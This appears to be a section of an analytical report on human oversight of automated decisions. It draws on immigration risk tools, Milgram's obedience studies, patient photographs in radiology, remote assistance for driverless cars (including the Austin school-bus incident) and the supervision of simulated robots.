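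One reason for low override rates is that a tool's recommendations may already match what its users would decide. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016, when the Obama administration hoped that ICE's tool would make detention less harsh. Officers objected so often that the administration kept changing the tool to reduce objections, going through 19 versions in about four years. Part of the later agreement therefore came from adapting the tool to the officers. An agency could cite such a low override rate as proof that its system is accurate, even though its staff had in effect overridden the original design.

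Agreement can't be the only reason, because the officers' objections changed while the tool stayed the same. As the 2016 election approached, they went from disagreeing with one version in about 4% of cases to almost 14%. They objected mostly to low-risk ratings, and their union had endorsed Donald Trump. They also disagreed more on Thursdays and less on Fridays, which probably had nothing to do with the detainees.

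In 2017 ICE altered the tool so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that releases then fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. If officers had been releasing people because of what they had learned about them, the change should have had less effect. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's advice, which may discourage officers from trying, whatever the detainee says.

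Fear of public blame would have the same effect. Albright cites Milwaukee's district attorney, who faced calls for his removal after his office set low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics noted that the decision was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. Officers may also lack time, since justifying a disagreement takes longer than accepting a recommendation. Any of these could explain a low override rate, so an agency that wants to know the reason has to find out how long officers spend on each case and what happens to those who disagree.

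In *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on frontline welfare staff, Sztandar-Sztanderska argues that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that lead people to over-rely on automated systems and neglected the circumstances in which caseworkers supervise those systems. The ICE cases support this, because the same officers became more or less willing to disagree when the politics, the tool or their supervisors changed.

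### Telling contact, expertise and incentives apart

Incentives are the easiest of the three to isolate, because they can change while the officials and their information stay the same. Kentucky's recommendation changed incentives by protecting judges from blame, and elections change them too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges who were up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and soon returned to normal. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra scrutiny altered the judges' decisions without making them noticeably better. In a randomised car-lending experiment described in *Rise of the Machines*, an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit per loan than human underwriters, with the largest gaps where an underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the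 lender's.

Some bail judges were consistently better than others, and a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. But years on the bench made no clear difference, perhaps because judges never find out when they have detained someone unnecessarily. How people approach the task may matter more than their experience. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice.

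None of these studies varied direct contact while keeping the rest of the job the same, so none isolates its effect. Probation officers meet people and on average override badly, but they also have policies to follow and good reason to fear a serious crime by someone they rated as low risk. The hotline staff whom De-Arteaga and colleagues studied did not meet the families, yet they still resisted many wrong scores. These two jobs differ in almost every other way, so comparing them does not show that contact makes overrides worse.

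The mid-Atlantic bail court could easily test this, because it already assigns cases to judges more or less at random and its judges already hold a hearing after they decide. On a randomly chosen half of the shifts, judges could instead ask the defendant a few questions at the hearing and decide afterward. Researchers could then use Angelova and colleagues' method to measure whether the questioning improved the judges' overrides. Repeating the test with the defendant in the courtroom would show whether the video link made a difference.

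## Does distance make overseers care less about the outcome?

A common worry about remote decisions is that people treat those they can't see worse than those in front of them. For this to make overrides worse, distance would have to weaken an overseer's concern for the people affected, or the feeling of being responsible for them. The overseer would have to check less carefully or become less willing to step in as a result, and that would have to cause more missed errors or more harmful overrides. In the housing case, a caseworker who never meets the claimant would have to care less about her, skim the bank statements for that reason, and so miss the wages that leave the account after two days.

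Any of these steps might not lead to the next. A caseworker who feels nothing for the claimant may still read every statement out of professional pride, and one who feels deeply for her may still uphold the rejection because nothing in the file mentions a brother. There is some evidence on each step, but it comes from different settings, and most of it doesn't involve an algorithm.

### Shocks through a wall

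The best-known evidence that distance weakens concern comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. Milgram recorded how many teachers continued to the last switch, at 450 volts. The task partly resembles oversight because the teacher was given an instruction, had signs that following it was harmful, and could refuse.

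Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram’s Experimental Conditions*, a textbook table, and a blog post by Miller (2014) give the results for different distances:

| Position of the learner | Teachers who continued to the last switch |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 65% |
| In another room, with audible protests | 62.5% |
| In the same room | 40% |
| In the same room, with the teacher forcing the learner to take the shock | 30% |

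Hearing the learner's protests made almost no difference, but being in the same room made a large one. Teachers in both of the middle two conditions knew that the learner was objecting, so missing information can't easily explain the difference between those conditions, although teachers in the same room could also see the pain. In a pilot study without any sound from the learner, every teacher went to the end. That result is weaker evidence about concern, because those teachers had little reason to think anything was wrong.

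Obedience was highest of the main results in the table, at 92.5%, when someone else delivered the shock and the teacher only helped. The teacher's role in this case resembles that of a clerk who handles one step of a long procedure, and is unrelated to the victim's distance.

These comparisons are weaker than they look. Milgram did not assign people to conditions at random, as Macmillan's *Obedience to Authority* points out. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb adds that Milgram ran the experiments at different times and tested the effect of distance only on men (Medical Xpress, 2024). *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 conditions with 740 participants, 43.6% of whom obeyed to the end. The closeness of teacher and learner was one of eight factors that predicted obedience. However, the study coded 14 features across only 21 conditions, so it is hard to be confident about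 the effect of any single feature.

Some teachers also doubted that the shocks were real, and the shocks were presumably easier to doubt when the learner was behind a wall. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) found that in 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed in the shocks gave weaker ones on average than people who didn't. Another reanalysis, described in Scientific American, found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the set-up. Both findings can be true if the doubters were a minority who tended to give stronger shocks. Part of the effect of distance may therefore come from disbelief, which is less likely to affect an official who knows that the claimants exist.

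Haslam and colleagues found that distance from the person giving orders, another of the eight factors, also had an effect. Medical Xpress reports that people generally obey an authority more when it is close by. Remote work may therefore have opposing effects, since a reviewer at home is further from the claimant but also further from a supervisor who discourages reversals.

Whether an overseer has dealt with someone before may matter, as well as how far away that person is. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, note that Milgram's "teachers" never taught and only checked answers, much as a case reviewer does. In their own experiment, 36 of 40 participants who only checked answers pressed all ten switches as instructed. Grzyb and Dolinski expected participants who first taught the learner to be less obedient, and the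 results partly supported this.

### Ladybirds on a conveyor belt

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues compared distances in a single experiment. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they gave 317 students ten ladybirds each, in clear capsules, and a machine that appeared to grind up whatever went in. Students had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died. One group sat two feet from the machine, and the others operated it over a video link with sound.

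Students on the video link killed more ladybirds, but *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (CSUN Today, 2017) reports that it made little difference whether they believed the machine was in California, where they were, or in Virginia. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness mattered more than physical distance. If so, a reviewer in the same building as the claimant could be as detached as one in another country.

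These students could see what they were doing and still showed less restraint, so adding video may not solve the problem. However, a claimant on a video call can object, unlike a ladybird. The experiment also had no correct number of ladybirds to kill, so it measured people's willingness to do harm rather than the ability a good overseer needs, which is to tell harmful decisions from justified ones.

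### The moral buffer

Mary Cummings, who studies how people work with automated systems, applied this worry to software. In *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* and later articles, she argued that an interface can act as a "moral buffer", a layer between people and the consequences of their actions that lets them feel detached. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes two ways this might happen. The interface may make the victim seem remote, as when a missile operator clicks on a target over 1,000 miles away. It may also seem to be in charge, so that the operator hands responsibility to it. She compares this to "social loafing", in which people make less effort in a group, with the computer as another member.

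An interface that seems to make the decision could affect an officer who interviews the claimant as much as a clerk who doesn't. So even if Cummings is right about moral buffers, some of their effect would come from automation and would remain if overseers met the people affected.

Her argument doesn't rest on an experiment, and her main examples have simpler explanations. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner that they thought was descending towards them. It was climbing, but the display didn't show the rate of change in altitude. In Iraq, Patriot missile crews shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. They had confusing displays, too little training and ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The crews would surely have wanted to spare allied pilots if they had understood what was on their screens, so a lack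 of concern is an unlikely cause.

Cummings also relies on the military historian Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers sometimes refuse to kill hand to hand but almost never refuse to fire from far away. These situations differ in much more than distance. She also says that 70% of Milgram's teachers refused when the learner was in sight, but that figure comes from the condition where they had to use physical force. When the learner was only in the same room, 60% refused. Cummings (2010) later called people's greater readiness to use deadly force at a distance "well-documented", but in 2017 Rutchick and colleagues described their ladybird study as the first experimental evidence that remoteness increases killing.

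### Crews who watch from far away

Military drone crews should be an extreme case of moral distance, since many work thousands of miles from the people they kill. Some crew members have nevertheless described severe distress, although *Drone Personnel* (2017) notes that academic writing often portrays them as video-game players with no emotional connection to the battlefield. Utrecht University discusses an open letter that four former American drone operators wrote in 2015, and the psychological disorders they experienced.

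This may be because of what the crews can see. Drones can stay over a place almost constantly, so a crew may watch a man with his family for days before a strike, and then watch what the strike does. The pilot of a conventional bomber is closer to the target but may see only a building. Similarly, a remote caseworker who follows one family's file for six months might come to care more about them than a counter clerk does about any of the sixty people they deal with in a day.

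However, distress doesn't prove that the crews acted with more restraint. Concern improves an override only if it influences the decision, and people can carry out a strike and suffer for it afterwards. Accounts from four people who chose to speak out also can't show how common such distress is. The four also blamed the organisation, describing "an institutional culture callous to the death of children and other innocents". If a workplace encourages indifference, a better view of the victims may make the work more painful without improving decisions.

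There is even less evidence on autonomous weapons, where the operator oversees a machine's decisions. *Conscientious Centaurs* describes research on the weapons' moral and psychological effects on users as sparse. Most of that research suggests either that the weapons will spare soldiers trauma or that they will leave soldiers morally detached.

### Does feeling responsible make people better overseers?

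In an experiment on human oversight itself, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, varied how much choice overseers had. They asked 274 people, recruited online, to supervise an autonomous delivery drone through ten short flights. Each round went as follows:

1. The participant watched video from the drone and its sensor readings for 30 seconds. An alarm then signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather.
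2. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six available, or greyed out all but four, two or one.
3. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant had a failure to judge. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

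People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to it and had understood and foreseen it less well. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference. The overseer's sense of responsibility therefore seems to depend on having some real choice, and a person who can only approve or reject may not have enough.

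These participants may still have cared about the outcome, since someone whose only available action leads to a crash is right to feel less responsible for it. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person without causal power isn't responsible, and the participants' ratings roughly match this view. The experiment can't show whether distance has a similar effect, because everyone watched the same kind of video from the same distance.

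The study also does not show that people oversee worse when they feel less responsible. Participants given only one action decided better and faster than the others, but mostly because the AI had removed every wrong answer. They used their veto on 22 of 700 occasions, compared with 6 to 11 in the other groups. In the first nine rounds, rejecting the single action was always a harmful override. A test of whether feeling less responsible makes people miss errors would need the AI to sometimes leave only a wrong action, when rejecting it could save the drone.

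Research on accountability comes closer to testing this. After the flight simulator study described earlier, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published another in 2000. Cummings reports that participants who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events that the automated aid failed to announce, followed fewer of its wrong directives, and did better at the task overall. The improvement came from changing what people had to answer for, so better information can't explain it. This is reasonably good evidence that motivation affects how many errors an overseer catches.

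But nobody's welfare was at stake in the simulator. These people were more careful because they had to answer to the experimenters. If accountability makes people careful even without sympathy, moral distance may do little harm in an office where reviewers have to explain their decisions. Remote staff could even be more accountable than officers in an interview room, because software can record which documents remote staff opened, while an officer may leave only a short note.

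Which mistakes people have to answer for also matters. According to Albright, the Kentucky judges feared blame only for releasing the wrong person. Similarly, reviewers at a benefit agency who must justify every reversal, but never a confirmation, could become less willing to correct wrongful rejections.

### A face beside the scan

Radiology is a good place to test whether a reminder of the person improves remote work, because radiologists often interpret scans of people they never meet and researchers can ask them to read the same scan twice. Yehonatan Turner, a trainee radiologist in Jerusalem, had noticed that he approached ultrasound patients, whom he met, differently from patients he knew only from CT scans. He and his colleagues photographed patients before their scans and set the hospital's software to show the photograph when a radiologist opened the file.

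RSNA's *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports the result that made the study famous. The study involved 318 patients and 15 radiologists, and all the radiologists said the patients' photographs made them feel more empathy. Three months after reporting incidental findings (abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan) in 81 scans, the same radiologists read those scans again without the photographs and left out about 80% of the findings. The abstract by Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008), *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, also gives 80%, but for 30 scans from a group of 267 patients. It calls for larger samples.

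The 80% figure is probably much too high because the researchers chose scans in which radiologists had already reported a finding. Suppose that 150 scans each show one harmless cyst, and that radiologists mention such a cyst 20% of the time, whether or not they see a photograph. In the first reading, with photographs, they mention 30 cysts. The researchers then select those 30 scans and remove the photographs, and the radiologists mention 6 of the cysts. The other 24, or 80%, are missing from the new reports, even though the photographs had no effect.

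Another part of the study avoids this problem. Turner randomly divided 96 scans into three groups, according to AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008). Radiologists read 32 scans with a photograph first and without one three months later, 38 in the opposite order, and 26 without a photograph both times. Reports included an average of 4.01 incidental findings with a photograph and 2.74 without, a drop of about a third. Reports were also longer with a photograph, at 59 words compared with 46.

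The increase appeared whether the photograph came with the first or second reading, so a general change between readings can't explain it. Ma (2008), in *Patient photos personalize imaging exams, affect radiologists’ approach to reading*, reports no consistent pattern for the 26 scans that never had a photograph. This supports the claim that photographs changed the reports, though the control group is small.

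It is less clear that the photographs worked by increasing concern, because they also showed the radiologists signs of illness. Photographs can also help in ways that don't depend on concern for the patient. *Improvement in detection of wrong-patient errors when radiologists include patient photographs* (Tridandapani, Olsen and Bhatti, 2015) found that they helped radiologists notice when an X-ray belonged to someone else. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* describes cases where they helped show which side of the body had been X-rayed or how the patient was positioned.

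In *Should the radiologist see your face, too?*, outside experts suggested to the Daily Herald that the effect might also fade once photographs became routine. Turner had not yet submitted the study for publication then.

### Later studies of patient photographs

Eye-tracking gives little support to the idea that a photograph makes radiologists look harder. Krupinski, Applegate and colleagues, in *Impact of patient photos on visual search during radiograph interpretation*, recorded where ten radiologists looked as they checked the position of tubes and lines in 21 chest X-rays. With a photograph on the screen, they spent less time on the X-ray because they kept glancing at the photograph. Researchers quoted in Applied Radiology's *Patient photos do not impede exam interpretation productivity* observed that radiologists seemed to allow a fixed time for each X-ray, including any time spent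 on the photograph, and suggested that this maintained both speed and accuracy. But checking tubes is a narrow task, and the extra incidental findings in Jerusalem may have come from a different kind of search.

A much larger study, *Patient Photograph Association With Radiologist Recommendations for Additional Imaging* (Guenette et al., 2024), found that radiologists recommended more imaging less often when the patient's electronic record displayed a photograph. The study examined 60,543 reports on head and neck scans from an American health system, and a photograph was displayed for 18% of them. Radiologists recommended more imaging in 7.5% of all reports. The odds of a recommendation were 15% lower when there was a photograph, or roughly one fewer recommendation per 100 reports. In Turner's experiment, by contrast, radiologists made more recommendations when they saw a photograph.

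The studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Turner counted recommendations of any sort for a few dozen scans, and he added the photographs himself. Guenette and colleagues analysed existing records, so patients with photographs may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. They found no clear sign that the patient's race changed the association. In comments reported by Radiology Business' *Does placing a patient’s photograph in the EHR influence radiologist behavior?*, they suggest that a photograph may make the decision more subject to personal feelings, but they don't know whether this helps patients. A radiologist who sees a worried face might hesitate to order another scan because it would be unpleasant, which could either spare the patient a pointless test or delay a diagnosis.

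Appearance can mislead doctors as well. The Daily Herald describes a Black girl whose doctors missed her cystic fibrosis for years, until a radiologist who had never met her saw her chest X-ray when she was eight.

### Are more findings better?

Turner's radiologists reported more incidental findings when they saw the patient's face, but nobody checked whether the additional findings helped the patients. Scott, Slavotinek and Glasziou (2023), in *First do no harm in responding to incidental imaging findings*, estimate that about 15% to 30% of all diagnostic imaging tests produce incidental findings. Some are cancers, and many are harmless. According to a commentary in *Diagnostic Imaging* on Turner's study, following up harmless findings exposes patients to more radiation, invasive procedures and anxiety.

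Turner's co-author, Irith Hadas-Halpern, told NBC News in *Patient photos help docs read CT scans better*, "We look but we don't always report." She was referring especially to findings that probably won't affect the patient. If radiologists noticed the same abnormalities with and without a photograph of the patient's face, but reported more of them with one, the photographs lowered their threshold for reporting without making them better at detecting disease. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the additional findings are serious and how bad it is to miss one.

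About 25% of incidental findings in the kidneys, thyroid and ovaries turn out to be malignant, according to Shaughnessy's summary of a large review. If that were true of the additional findings too, reporting 100 more would reveal 25 cancers and put 75 people through unnecessary follow-up. That would be worthwhile if missing a cancer were more than three times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up, which it surely is for any cancer that would cause harm. But a finding that a radiologist would leave out without a photograph is probably less suspicious than average. If only 2 in 100 were malignant, missing a cancer would have to be more than 49 times as bad for reporting to be worthwhile.

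## How well do remote operators judge live situations?

People who remotely help driverless vehicles have to judge a street while it changes, using whatever the vehicle's sensors send them, whereas a radiologist can go back to the same scan as often as necessary.

Drawing on definitions from the engineering body SAE International, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) distinguish remote assistance from remote driving in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*. In remote assistance, the vehicle's software does all the driving, and a person elsewhere gives it information or advice when it can't manage a situation. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. If a removal van blocks the lane, a remote assistant might confirm that the van is parked and approve a path around it, while a remote driver would steer the car around it.

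Delay affects remote driving far more than remote assistance. A car at 25 miles per hour covers about 11 metres a second, so if the picture takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the car is already more than three metres ahead of where it appears. The driver's command then takes time to travel back. If the car is stopped behind a parked van, a picture that is a second old will usually still be accurate. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance.

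Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote assistance also has a weakness, because the vehicle first has to stop. A remote driver could take over a moving lorry before some roadworks and drive it for miles, if the connection held. They compared the two systems without testing them on the road, and Hans works for a company that provides remote driving. Most companies with driverless vehicles have still chosen remote assistance. When Markey, a US senator, questioned seven of them in February 2026, Aurora (2026) and five others replied that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla lets its staff take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

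Under remote assistance, what the overseer sees depends largely on the software. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, explains in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents do not continuously monitor vehicles and respond only to requests. Suppose that the software is about to make 100 serious misjudgements and asks for help before 60 of them, and that agents answer 57 of those 60 requests correctly. The agents are right on 95% of requests, but the detection rate, h, is only 57%. Better agents could not raise it above 60%, because the other 40 misjudgements never reach them.

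### From the prompt to the answer

Situation awareness has three levels. A driver who is already at the scene builds them up gradually, while a remote assistant has to start from nothing each time a request arrives. Imagine that a car has stopped behind a lorry with its hazard lights on, and its software asks an agent whether it can go around:

1. The agent has to regain context. A driver would have watched the lorry pull over and someone climb out. The agent may have been helping a different car in another city a few seconds ago, and doesn't yet know which road this is or how long the car has been waiting. Without that history, even a clear picture can be hard to interpret.
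2. The agent has to notice what matters in the picture, which is the first level of awareness. The man unloading boxes may be hidden behind the lorry. What the agent can hear varies too. Zoox's staff can hear what the vehicle's system hears, while Motional's get the outside cameras and sensors but no sound from the cabin.
3. The agent has to understand the scene. Hazard lights could mean that the lorry is making a delivery, has broken down or is about to reverse. This is the second level, and it depends on knowledge of roads as well as on the camera.
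4. The agent has to predict what will happen by the time the car moves, which is the third level. The man may step out with another box. Delay matters here because the agent is predicting from a picture that is already slightly old.
5. The agent answers, often by choosing from a few options. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", the agent can't warn the car about the man with the boxes.

The agent may then watch what the car does and could correct a bad answer if there is still time. In Waymo's system, however, the agent returns to a general pool once the car proceeds. An agent who gives a wrong answer may not find out unless a supervisor later reviews it.

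Distance accounts for very little of the time a remote agent takes to respond. In its reply to Markey, Waymo put the average time between a request and the advice at "a matter of seconds". The median one-way network delay is about 0.15 seconds for agents in the United States and 0.25 seconds for agents in the Philippines, so a round trip takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. If the whole exchange took eight seconds, moving the agent from the Philippines to Michigan would save 0.2 of them. The time not spent on the network would go on finding a free agent, regaining context and deciding.

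### The school bus in Austin

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped.

In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. While a Waymo car waited for the school bus, three vehicles overtook the bus in the next lane. The car's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed in the lane next to the Waymo before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose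 stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed, and there was no crash.

The "No" was a harmful override if the car would otherwise have kept waiting. But the car might have driven on anyway, since Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers and sometimes requests help even when it could confidently proceed. The order of events makes it more likely that the car would have kept waiting, but the NTSB has not reported what the software had determined by itself.

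Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them had human drivers, so being at the scene did not guarantee the right decision. But this doesn't show that the agent did as well as a typical driver would have. Some of the five may have seen the lights and ignored them because they were in a hurry, which is a different failure from misreading a picture. The last driver may have just followed the Waymo. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, estimates very roughly that Waymo's record of passing school buses was ten times worse than human drivers'. But his estimate covers the whole system, including any incidents in which the software never consulted an agent.

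The agent may have made the mistake because the stop arms were hard to see on the screen, or because the agent took the red lights for hazard lights. The agent may also have understood everything and pressed the wrong button. The prompt asked only what was there and whether its signals were on, so the agent didn't have to predict anything. After the agent answered "No", nobody had to consider whether a child might cross the road.

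Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had left the agent with an outdated picture. Both questions are reasonable, but no evidence yet shows that either problem explains the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo agents who hold foreign licences work in the Philippines. Waymo's usual delay for American centres is about 0.15 seconds, which would hardly matter when the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. A frozen picture from before the bus turned on its signals could have misled the agent, but so could a small or blurred picture that arrived instantly, even if the agent had been in Austin.

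Koopman warned against guessing the cause before the NTSB had finished, and expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months. Investigators also have more to explain than the remote agent's answer. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, Austin's school district had counted at least 19 incidents in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. In December, a month before the agent answered "No", Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

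### Can the vehicle reject bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would ignore guidance based on an outdated picture if it conflicted with reality. Motional said its car would not proceed if it detected an object in the planned path, whatever the agent suggested. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

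The car can catch some of a remote agent's mistakes more easily than others. If an agent approves a path around a parked lorry and a cyclist then enters it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait without the agent's help. In Austin, the software prompted an agent to say whether the bus had active signals, presumably because its own detection was uncertain, and all the car's sensors may have shown a clear way past the bus. A car that relies on a person for an answer has little basis for rejecting it, especially when the road ahead is clear.

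The vehicle's own checks protect better against a slow link than against a remote agent who misunderstands the scene. A company that relies on these checks to make remote assistance safe needs to know how often agents get questions about the scene wrong.

### What the companies disclosed

The companies told Markey a fair amount about where their operators work and how fast their connections are. The figures come from their letters and from later correspondence with his office:

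| Company | Where remote operators work | One-way delay in milliseconds | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to the operator, 80 back | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given | 7½ hours of active work |
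| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 within the US, 250 from abroad | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | Not given |

None of them disclosed how often vehicles ask for help or how often operators give wrong answers. Waymo has around 70 agents on duty at any time, about half of them in the Philippines, for 3,000 vehicles, but this is weak evidence of how often the cars need help. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so there would be a request every six miles if every agent answered one a minute, day and night, and one every 57 miles if every agent answered one every ten minutes. The ratio of 43 vehicles per agent also doesn't show how rushed agents are, because each agent handles one request at a time instead of watching 43 cars at once.

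Waymo measures whether its agents are correct and how long they take, so it must have some idea of how often they are wrong. It called its figures on requests and its records of individual incidents confidential, and said publishing them would help competitors. Its letter, sent five weeks after the Austin incident, did not mention that incident. May Mobility withheld similar information, but Motional stated that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss.

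TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, visited one of Waymo's remote assistance centres, reviewed training and daily work, and confirmed that the company followed the industry's recommended practice. The audit is evidence of good procedures, but Waymo reported no error rates from it, and a properly trained agent can still make a mistake such as answering "No" about a school bus.

Working conditions vary between companies. May Mobility's staff take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work, while Aurora's work 12-hour day or night shifts, with breaks. Waymo removes an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. Knowing this might make agents look more carefully, but they also know that the company times them. Without error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the longer shifts or the time pressure lead to more mistakes.

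The job also changes as the software improves. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles, such as parked vans. By 2026, its cars handled more of these by themselves, and the share was about 6%. These figures don't show how far the number of requests fell, but they suggest that a larger share of agents' work now involves situations that are still difficult for the software. Error rates could therefore rise even if agents are as careful as before, so error rates from 2022 would be a poor guide to the present.

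### When waiting does harm

An agent could avoid the Austin mistake by telling every car to stay where it was, but this would also do harm because a stopped car can block the road. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and could not clear the road. In 2026, a driverless car stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle.

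Tandon and colleagues chose these cases to show what can go wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often stopping does harm. But they show that an agent who is unsure can't assume waiting is harmless. The harm an error does also changes quickly. Keeping a car still for another minute matters little in an empty side street but a great deal when an ambulance is behind it. The car's cameras may show the ambulance, but an agent trying to work out whether a bus has its lights on may not look for it.

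Agents have to make these trade-offs quickly, and some may do so better than others. The same is true of people who supervise robots, and researchers have studied them in an experiment.

### A robot in a tunnel

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 staff and PhD students at an Australian research agency and a university to supervise a simulated robot as it explored four unknown tunnels. Participants had to help the robot cover as much ground as possible before time ran out. The screen showed the robot's cameras, its status and a map that grew as the robot moved. Participants could step in once in each tunnel, by marking a place on the map for the robot to go.

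The researchers designed each tunnel so that the robot eventually ran into trouble, such as getting stuck in a narrow passage. Every participant saw the same recording of each tunnel until they intervened. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point to measure how far the robot would have travelled, and compared that with the distance it covered when nobody intervened.

The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall. Experienced operators knew that the robot sometimes freed itself, and gave it more time. They were also better at pointing it away from the obstacle. In the first tunnel, novices and people with moderate experience sent the robot into a narrow passage that it couldn't easily get through.

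Waiting longer paid off. Both of the more experienced groups got the robot to cover more ground than the novices did. With a novice's help, it covered no more ground on average than it did alone (p = 0.13), and some novices made it do worse. The novices did not seem to realise this. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the most experienced group at 6.8, while people with moderate experience gave themselves only 4.2. (Only 19 of the participants answered this question.)

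In the third tunnel, the robot did better without any human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it set off down a long tunnel it had already explored and ignored a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, probably because most were watching for a robot that had stopped. The camera view would have looked normal because the robot was moving freely, so an operator had to compare its route with the map and predict that it would waste its remaining time.

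The rules of the experiment made this result more likely. Participants could intervene only once, so anyone who did so early could not correct the mistake at the end, whereas a real operator could have stepped in again. Participants also knew that their job was to intervene, which may have made them more ready to do so than someone who watches a robot every day.

Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help, and novices felt this most strongly. This would have helped when the robot was stuck against a wall, because software can detect that a robot isn't moving. It might not have helped in the third tunnel, where the robot chose the wrong route without any difficulty, so nothing would have triggered a request. Waymo's agents also depend on requests, so they may never find out when a car makes a mistake with high confidence.

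The experiment is small, and its statistics probably make the differences look more certain than they are, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 trials as independent although each person contributed four. Everyone worked remotely, so Jiang and colleagues couldn't test whether someone in the tunnel would have done better. They do show that people with the same screen can differ a lot in how well they use it. If a company found that its remote operators made worse decisions than drivers at the scene, it would have to check whether the drivers were more experienced before it blamed the distance.

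### Checking an alert by ear

Some remote overseers have to judge a live event from sound alone, and how much they can find out depends heavily on whether there is anyone to question. Suppose an ambulance service uses software that listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher when a call sounds like a cardiac arrest. A woman calls to say that her father has collapsed and is snoring. The dispatcher can ask her whether he responds to her voice and how often he takes a breath. Her answers can provide information that no one has yet given the software.

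Accurate software may add little when dispatchers can already recognise most cardiac arrests without help. Suppose dispatchers recognise 90 of every 100 arrests on their own, and the software flags 85 of the 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, the software would flag eight or nine of the ten arrests that the dispatchers missed. But both will often miss the same arrests, for instance when the caller is in another room and can't describe the patient. The software might then flag only four of the ten. If the dispatchers acted on half of those alerts, they would recognise 92 arrests instead of 90.

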